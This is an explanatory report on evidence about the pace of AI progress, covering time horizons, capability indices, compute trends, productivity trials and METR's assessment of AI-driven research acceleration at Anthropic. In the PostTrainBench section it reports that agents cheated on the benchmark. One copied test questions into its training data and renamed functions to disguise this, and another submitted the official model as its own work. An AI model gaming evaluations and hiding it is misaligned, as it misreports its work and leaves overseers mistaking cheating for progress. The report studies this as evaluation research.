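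Doublings in task length may also not be equally hard everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour. This may explain some of the acceleration seen in 2024.

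However, it can't explain all of it. From Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days on the harder part of the scale.

METR's own staff worry more about running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. In the January set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models already succeeded at most of it. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, those few determine where the curve crosses 50%, and one faulty task can shift the estimate by hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) advised against taking the number literally. Other tests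 saturate too. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which means the test can't show the upper limit of the model's ability to break into software.

### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI notes that a single test typically becomes too easy within one to three years, so measuring a long trend requires linking several tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index links 41. If models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a harder new one, B's two scores show how much harder the new test is, so A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test. With many models and tests, Epoch AI can estimate every test's difficulty and every model's ability at once. A logistic curve for each test then converts a model's position on the index into its expected score on that test.

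The units are arbitrary, like degrees on a thermometer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra reached 166 in September 2026, where the reference point is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. That is a gain of about 16 points a year. The overall score does not show differences between subjects. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

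Todd reports that Epoch AI sees a faster trend in the index from early 2024. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none in WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, though there was little data from before 2024. Progress on tasks whose results are hard to check may not have sped up at all.

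The answer may also depend on the choice of scale, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale for AI has units that always represent the same amount of ability, so a higher score shows that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. For the same models, the Epoch index has risen roughly in a straight line since 2024, while time horizons have risen exponentially. The objection is weaker for time horizons than for most scores, because an hour of a programmer's time has a market price. But it is still unclear whether going from week-long tasks to month-long ones is as big an advance as going from one-hour tasks to four-hour ones.

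### Chips and algorithms

The other two trends concern inputs to AI, namely the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers often multiply the two and call the product "effective compute".

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast, but its growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow too.

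Growth in computing power slowed at about the time that time horizons began to grow faster. One explanation, suggested in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, is that companies used more of their chips for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Reinforcement learning once took a tiny share of the computing budget, so companies could multiply it many times over without buying much new hardware. After it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 does not yet show that slowdown.

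Estimates of progress in algorithms measure how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same result. A common estimate is a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years one at a time in small models, they could account for a gain of less than tenfold. They also found evidence that most of the rest depends on scale. When they trained transformers alongside the design that transformers replaced, the transformers' advantage grew with computing power. No single number describes the gain from such a method, which might be twice as efficient in a small model and hundreds of times as efficient in a very large one.

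This undermines the common method of projecting chips and algorithms separately and multiplying the results. If part of the gain from algorithms appears only because models keep getting bigger, a slowdown in chips would slow both. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch index. If computing power stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling every year, the index would therefore rise by about seven points a year, less than half the recent rate of 16. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, even seven would be too high.

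### Tidy tasks and real work

METR chose tasks that a computer can score, with clear instructions and no need to consult anyone, but most jobs are messier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. METR has also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

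The November revision added some tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on these tasks as well. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

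Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

The largest gap appears in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the two companies. It finds that, at 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

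The larger ratio is probably too high, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from index scores. If Astra's horizon of a working week is for 50% success, as METR's headline numbers usually are, and is 5.5 to 14 times as long as its 80% horizon, then its 80% horizon would be three to seven hours. The 80% standard is also harsh on real work because an employee may ask for something that no one could do. METR knows that most of its own tasks are possible, since people have done them. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no AI can succeed 80% of the time at any task length, however capable it is.

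Even so, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved as quickly at office work as at METR's tasks, office work would lag by a year and a half at 105 days per doubling, or three years at seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers some support for this. It found similarly exponential trends, starting from very different levels, in fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Naam's data, however, suggest that the lag is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Those data cover only four months at one company, but they are the only record of their kind that bears directly on whether the gap is closing.

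### Where the curves could bend

Exponential growth in the physical world always ends, and the end is hard to see coming. The usual alternative to an exponential is an S-shaped curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If time horizons had a ceiling of 160 hours, then at 16 hours they would still be growing 90% as fast as they would without one, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 105 days to about 117. No current measurement could detect that change, yet the horizon would never reach a working month of 167 hours.

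METR prefers an exponential to an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and because tiny changes lead to very different estimates of the ceiling when the data cover only the early part of the curve. That sensitivity is a sound reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

Money could limit the growth of computing power. Todd estimates that the price of computing power has historically fallen by around 30% a year. Even if that continues, spending would have to rise by 75% a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold annually, and after five years it would be 16 times as high. Revenue has so far grown faster than that. Todd calculates that it rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 at the leading companies other than Google. But the price of computing power rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, and any further rise would make the same growth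 more expensive. Electricity may be harder to buy than chips. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of capacity for its computers, about 40 times what Tianhe-2 drew when Urban was writing, and few places can supply many times that much power at short notice. The shortage of human text that Chan and colleagues expect after 2028 could also slow progress.

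A break in the chip trend would be the easiest to notice and interpret, because chip sales can be compared with prices. If sales flattened while prices rose, a shortage of factories or power stations would be limiting growth, which could resume once companies built more. If both fell, customers would no longer think more AI was worth paying for, which would be much stronger evidence against claim 2. A break in the algorithm trend would show if training a model to a fixed score stopped getting cheaper from year to year, even at the largest scale.

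One model with a disappointing time horizon would be weak evidence of a break in the trend. After a year, doubling times of 105 days and seven months lead to horizons that differ by a factor of 3.4, which is less than the width of the interval for Mythos alone. To show a break, several leading models in a row, from more than one company, would need to have horizons no longer than their predecessors', on a set of tasks that includes many they still fail. On the Epoch index, a real break would appear as slower gains in both mathematics and software, since a slowdown in only one could mean that a company had shifted its attention.

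Progress could also accelerate. Many people expect time horizons to start growing faster than exponentially, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on Todd's post objected that junior programmers who can deliver a feature in a few weeks are clearly not ready to direct a project lasting years. If time horizons do grow this way, each doubling should take less time than the one before, so three or four successively shorter doublings would be better evidence than one impressive model. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous year. The faster rise alone does not show what caused it. When Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two, Todd thought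 the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, which Anthropic could not repeat every two months.

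## Experiments on how much AI speeds up programming and research

The first step in Claim 4 is that AI makes the people who build it more productive, which researchers can test by experiment. Time horizons don't show this, because they measure what a model can finish without help. In the best experiment so far, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. Newer tools probably speed them up, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. AI agents that do research on their own carry out a plan well but seldom abandon one that isn't working.

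### The trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

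In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. AI is the likely cause because assignment was random. Earlier field experiments reported gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted output such as lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Its developers wrote 47% more lines with AI for each hour they had expected a task to take. If Becker and colleagues had measured lines per hour actually worked, they would have found a gain of nearly a quarter instead of a slowdown.

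Almost everyone had expected the opposite. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, machine-learning experts by 38% and the developers by 24%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), so their mistake was specifically about how AI affected their speed.

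A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but a developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe it would otherwise have taken 89 minutes. Developers therefore overestimated how fast they worked with AI, relative to working without it, by about half. An error of that size would turn a real twofold speed-up into a reported threefold one, so employees' own estimates need caution. However, nobody has shown that the error stays the same as the tools improve.

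Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, but the evidence on that point is unclear.

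Several of these conditions are among the least favourable to AI in programming. In an earlier laboratory experiment, AI cut the time needed to write a very basic web server by 56%. AI researchers often write new code for a single experiment, so the 19% slowdown may not have applied to them even with the tools of early 2025.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

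In a trial like this, developers have to do about half their tasks without AI, and more of them now refuse to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the developer holds back the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is only 10%.

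Other problems probably push the estimate in the same direction. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people tend to abandon the slowest of those tasks, the ones they finish make unaided work look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. And some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

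At least one distortion could make AI look more useful than it is, though. Some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, and saving ten hours on a task nobody would have done without it is worth less than ten hours.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, which supports the view that the missing tasks would have raised the average. The size of that increase can't be estimated from the data, because the most promising tasks never entered the trial.

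In its progress report for the same winter, METR wrote that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, but METR based the claim on conversations with developers as well as measurements, and the measurements alone don't rule out a slowdown. The trial also came before GPT-6 Astra and the other models of late 2026.

### Code that passes its tests

The slowdown of 2025 was surprising partly because AI was already doing well on programming benchmarks. The best models then could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. Automated tests check whether each solution works. METR (2026) checked how many of those solutions the projects would want.

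METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score to adjust for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models' approval rate was 24 percentage points below their test score.

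Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or in the wrong style. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the problem at all. OpenAI warns that benchmarks can also be too strict, because tests written for one particular change may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for such cases in 27 issues and found one, so in these projects the tests were too lenient far more often than too strict.

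The models may be capable of better work than the study showed, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise a change after the maintainer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. The study helps to explain how a model could pass half of a benchmark and still slow people down. Programmers who use AI spend less effort writing code and more checking it, which saves time only if checking and repairing the code is quicker than writing it. METR also found signs that approval by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but these signs mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

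### Agents that train other models

In other experiments, AI does the whole task. For RE-Bench, published in 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The best agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and scored slightly higher with eight hours. Those agents are now very old, and the tasks in newer benchmarks are closer to a complete piece of AI development.

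*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent has ten hours and a single high-end chip to improve one of four small models on one of seven tests. It gets no starting code or data, but it can search the internet. A separate model checks for cheating, and any run it flags receives the small model's score from before the agent's training. The table gives weighted averages over the seven tests.

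| Model being tested | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 |
| Untrained, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Official version, trained by the model's developer | 51.1 |

Progress has been quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored only 9.9% as the agent. But the second row shows how much of the gain is superficial. Untrained models often fail because they format the answer wrongly, and a few examples correct that without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily and further progress to be much harder. Several later projects have raised scores by structuring the agent's work, for example into explicit steps for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes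 these projects and takes a different approach, generating many practice tasks and using records of agents' work on them to teach a model the skill itself.

AI agents have beaten human teams on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had the advantage of more compute, since official versions take thousands of chip-hours to train, but the agent had to improve only one score, while official versions have to be good at many things.

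Some agents cheated to raise their scores. Opus 4.6, the best performer, also cheated most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one case it copied test questions into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, repeatedly failed to train its model and then submitted the official version instead. This is a practical problem for recursive self-improvement, because a company that lets agents improve AI by maximizing a score could mistake cheating for progress and build its next system on it.

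*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench to separate failures in the details from failures in the overall plan, which average scores don't distinguish. It counted a change of strategy whenever an agent switched its training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages. Agents did so in only 74 of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next, or 2.1%. They rarely switched even on competition mathematics, where their scores stayed near zero. Their initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Whatever the test, Anthropic's Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of a model's parameters, and OpenAI's Codex by adjusting only a small share of them.

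Lim and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 several things it might have lacked: a research journal, a library of training know-how and a second AI to review its results. With these, the agent executed much better, closing 75% of the gap between the untrained and official models on three tests, up from 49%. It adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details, but none of the 21 about changing strategy. On a programming test, it wrote the code for the reinforcement learning that the reviewer had recommended, but never ran it.

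A short human instruction improved the agent's results where the extra help had not. The researchers split a run in progress into two branches, with the same partly trained model and the same remaining budget. In one branch the agent continued alone, and in the other a person told it once to switch strategy. The second branch did better on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points. Since the instruction was the only planned difference, this is unusually direct evidence that agents can carry out better plans than they choose for themselves.

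The experiment used one small model and an agent from February 2026, so the weakness may not last. But in preliminary runs, the newer Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave less reliable results than Opus 4.6, because they varied widely from run to run or trained on the test. If the pattern holds in real research, a few human decisions could remain valuable long after AI does most of the work, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument.

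### Picking ideas and writing papers

Specially trained AI has chosen between research ideas better than experts, even though the task might seem to need the judgement that those agents lacked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and tested whether AI could predict which had performed better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it consult earlier papers. It then chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and the other leading models did no better than guessing.

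For the human comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs in groups of five. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the AI on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could be partly luck. Wen and colleagues afterwards used the same answers to identify the best researcher on each topic, and these researchers were right 60% of the time. The 25 researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a laboratory would before committing months of work.

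In a more realistic test using unpublished ideas, which no model could have seen, the AI was right 63.6% of the time. That would help a company decide which experiments to run first, though somebody would still have to propose the two ideas and their goal. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to models with only 8 billion parameters, which would need little enough computing power to make forecasts for thousands of ideas.

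*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities that attempts the whole research process. The system proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing work, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper. In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

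The workshop had a low bar for acceptance, taking 70% of submissions compared with the main conference's 32%. One acceptance out of three is below the workshop's average, although three typical human papers would get one or none accepted about a fifth of the time. The team's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. People had also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, though they didn't edit them. The system would have produced the same papers without that selection, but somebody would have had to find them among many weaker ones.

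Lu and colleagues also report that newer models write better papers, as judged by another AI. On papers from 2025, this AI judge agreed with the conference's decisions about as often as human reviewers agree with one another. But it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, a mistake human reviewers make 17% of the time. The improvement is probably real, since the same judge scored every model, but its scores are a poor guide to whether the papers deserve publication.

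### An experiment on AI progress itself

Researchers can use a coin flip or a split run to establish that AI caused a difference on an already defined task. But much of research consists of other work, such as deciding which problem deserves a year of work, dividing it among fifty people, and judging when a result justifies an expensive training run. Projects also don't speed up as much as the tasks AI helps with, because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest. Kwa (2026) similarly warns that eight times more code does not mean eight times more research, but still infers from an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with that inference.

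Measuring AI's effect on AI progress directly would take an experiment on teams. A company could give twenty small research teams the same amount of computing power, three months and one goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Ten teams, chosen at random, would use the newest AI system, and the other ten would use the system from six months earlier. Chan and colleagues already want companies to report efficiency gains of this kind to governments, because such gains could be a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun.

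This design avoids most of the problems that spoiled METR's second trial. Few researchers would refuse to work with a six-month-old AI assistant. They couldn't hold back particular tasks, because the assignment would cover everything the team did. The number of agents running at once wouldn't matter either, because the company would measure what each team achieved, not the hours spent on each task.

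The result would also help test the mathematical models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress sustains its own acceleration if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Six months of recent progress is about eight points, so to meet that threshold, teams with the newer system would have to achieve roughly three times as much as the others. METR cautions that assigning whole developers to one condition makes effects harder to detect than assigning single tasks. The same applies to teams, but a threefold effect is large. If equally equipped teams typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.6, ten teams in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a threefold gain from a 1.5-fold gain.

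An outside group would need to keep the final tests secret, because agents often trained on the answers in PostTrainBench. The company could also include the two tests that Ho and Whitfill propose, by repeating the winning methods in larger models and giving half of each group twice as much compute. Three months is too short to show the value of an idea that takes a year to produce results, so the experiment would measure improvements to existing methods better than the invention of new ones.

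## Evidence from inside the AI companies

No company has yet run such an experiment on its own teams, so the evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI progress, the first step in claim 4, comes from observing what happens inside the companies. Most of it is figures the companies choose to publish. The main exception is an outside investigation of Anthropic that METR finished in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. The acceleration is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain and people still dispute its cause.

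### The companies' own figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved and added to its shared codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures only quantity.

The 80% figure has a similar weakness. AI makes code easy to produce, so people ask for more, including code they would never have bothered to write by hand. If programmers wrote as much as before and AI added four nearly useless lines for each of theirs, AI's share would also be 80%.

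Two other Anthropic figures measure success rather than volume. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The first result is more informative about research, where vague tasks are common. The second test has a single number to improve, which suits AI well, and a 52-fold speedup of a test program doesn't make a whole training run 52 times cheaper.

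Anthropic also says AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This measure is closer to what claim 4 requires than any count of code. But it depends on what the company counts as high-level supervision, and AI's share of the work may differ from its share of the value.

None of this measures how fast AI itself is improving. Anthropic gave a rough answer in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Outsiders could not check this or the other figures. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the coding results, which Anthropic published days after filing to sell shares to the public.

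### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list of the data, including measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

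The data covered models that Anthropic never released, and the evaluators could date each one by when it became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this one of the most useful details in the assessment. A model can help researchers build its successor long before the public sees it, so a chart based on release dates would show some progress too late and omit progress in models that were never released.

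METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text. The evaluators worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its AI, mostly for data analysis. One evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

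Anthropic also cancelled one part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That part was meant to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

### How much faster

The main public evidence is the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments with redrawn versions of METR's chart, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

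The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on the difficulty that the index assigns to each test, because the harder the newest tests are compared with the old ones, the larger the advance a model has made by passing them. When the evaluators changed their assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

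Adding models from every developer to the analysis reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have scored the older ones too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, which would favour the lower estimate. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, so that a comparison with them hides some of Anthropic's progress. That would favour the higher estimate.

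Mowshowitz concedes that the scores of public models alone could also reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that much less plausible, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (a company's published report on a model's abilities and risks). But the data still fit a combination of a jump and a faster pace. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one.

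The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper slope adds to the lead every month, while a company can repeat a jump from a larger model only by paying for a still larger one.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the interval for the index, and it also reflects nonpublic evidence.

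### What Anthropic removed

METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The evaluators could tell readers where this material had affected their conclusions, but not what it showed. They also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still disagree with them.

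Anthropic said it redacted the information because other developers could use it to speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

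The reason is believable, because a description of which methods worked would be valuable to a competitor. It is less convincing as an explanation for redacting all of the subjects. A competitor would learn little from knowing only that research compute had grown 1.5 times or three times as fast as before, but that fact would greatly help outsiders work out what AI contributed.

The redactions affect the assessment's more alarming findings most. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR foresaw no bottleneck in compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. The analysis of bottlenecks is missing, so readers can't tell whether METR found strong evidence against them or merely saw no sign of them. METR also reported that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important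 parts of training, but that researchers saw "signs of life". It did not describe those signs in enough detail for readers to judge how near such contributions are.

### The August risk report

METR also had access to a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version says that AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall effect might plausibly be more than twofold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

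Both versions can be literally true, but they leave different impressions, because a reader told "less than two" could imagine 1.2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

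The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses two as a threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that the policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

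That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the assessment and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that part of that period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate. If progress had once run 20% above METR's baseline for long enough to count as sustained, twice that baseline would be only 1.7 times the policy's rate.

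### How much faster the researchers must be

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes researchers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company with a fourfold uplift would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Their experiments would still take as long to run, so labour uplift has to be larger than the acceleration in research it produces.

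Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple formula for this:

pace of progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour and research compute are both expressed as multiples of their earlier levels. If AI raised the pace 1.7-fold while research compute stayed fixed, labour would have to rise to 1.7<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 2.6, times its earlier amount. If compute grew by the same factor as labour, a 1.7-fold increase in each would be enough, because the exponents add up to 1.

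| Pace of progress | Labour needed if research compute is fixed | Labour needed if research compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 3 |

The formula describes progress in software, while the capability index also reflects growth in training compute. Cotra points out that the required uplift is therefore even larger. If software and training compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If software contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

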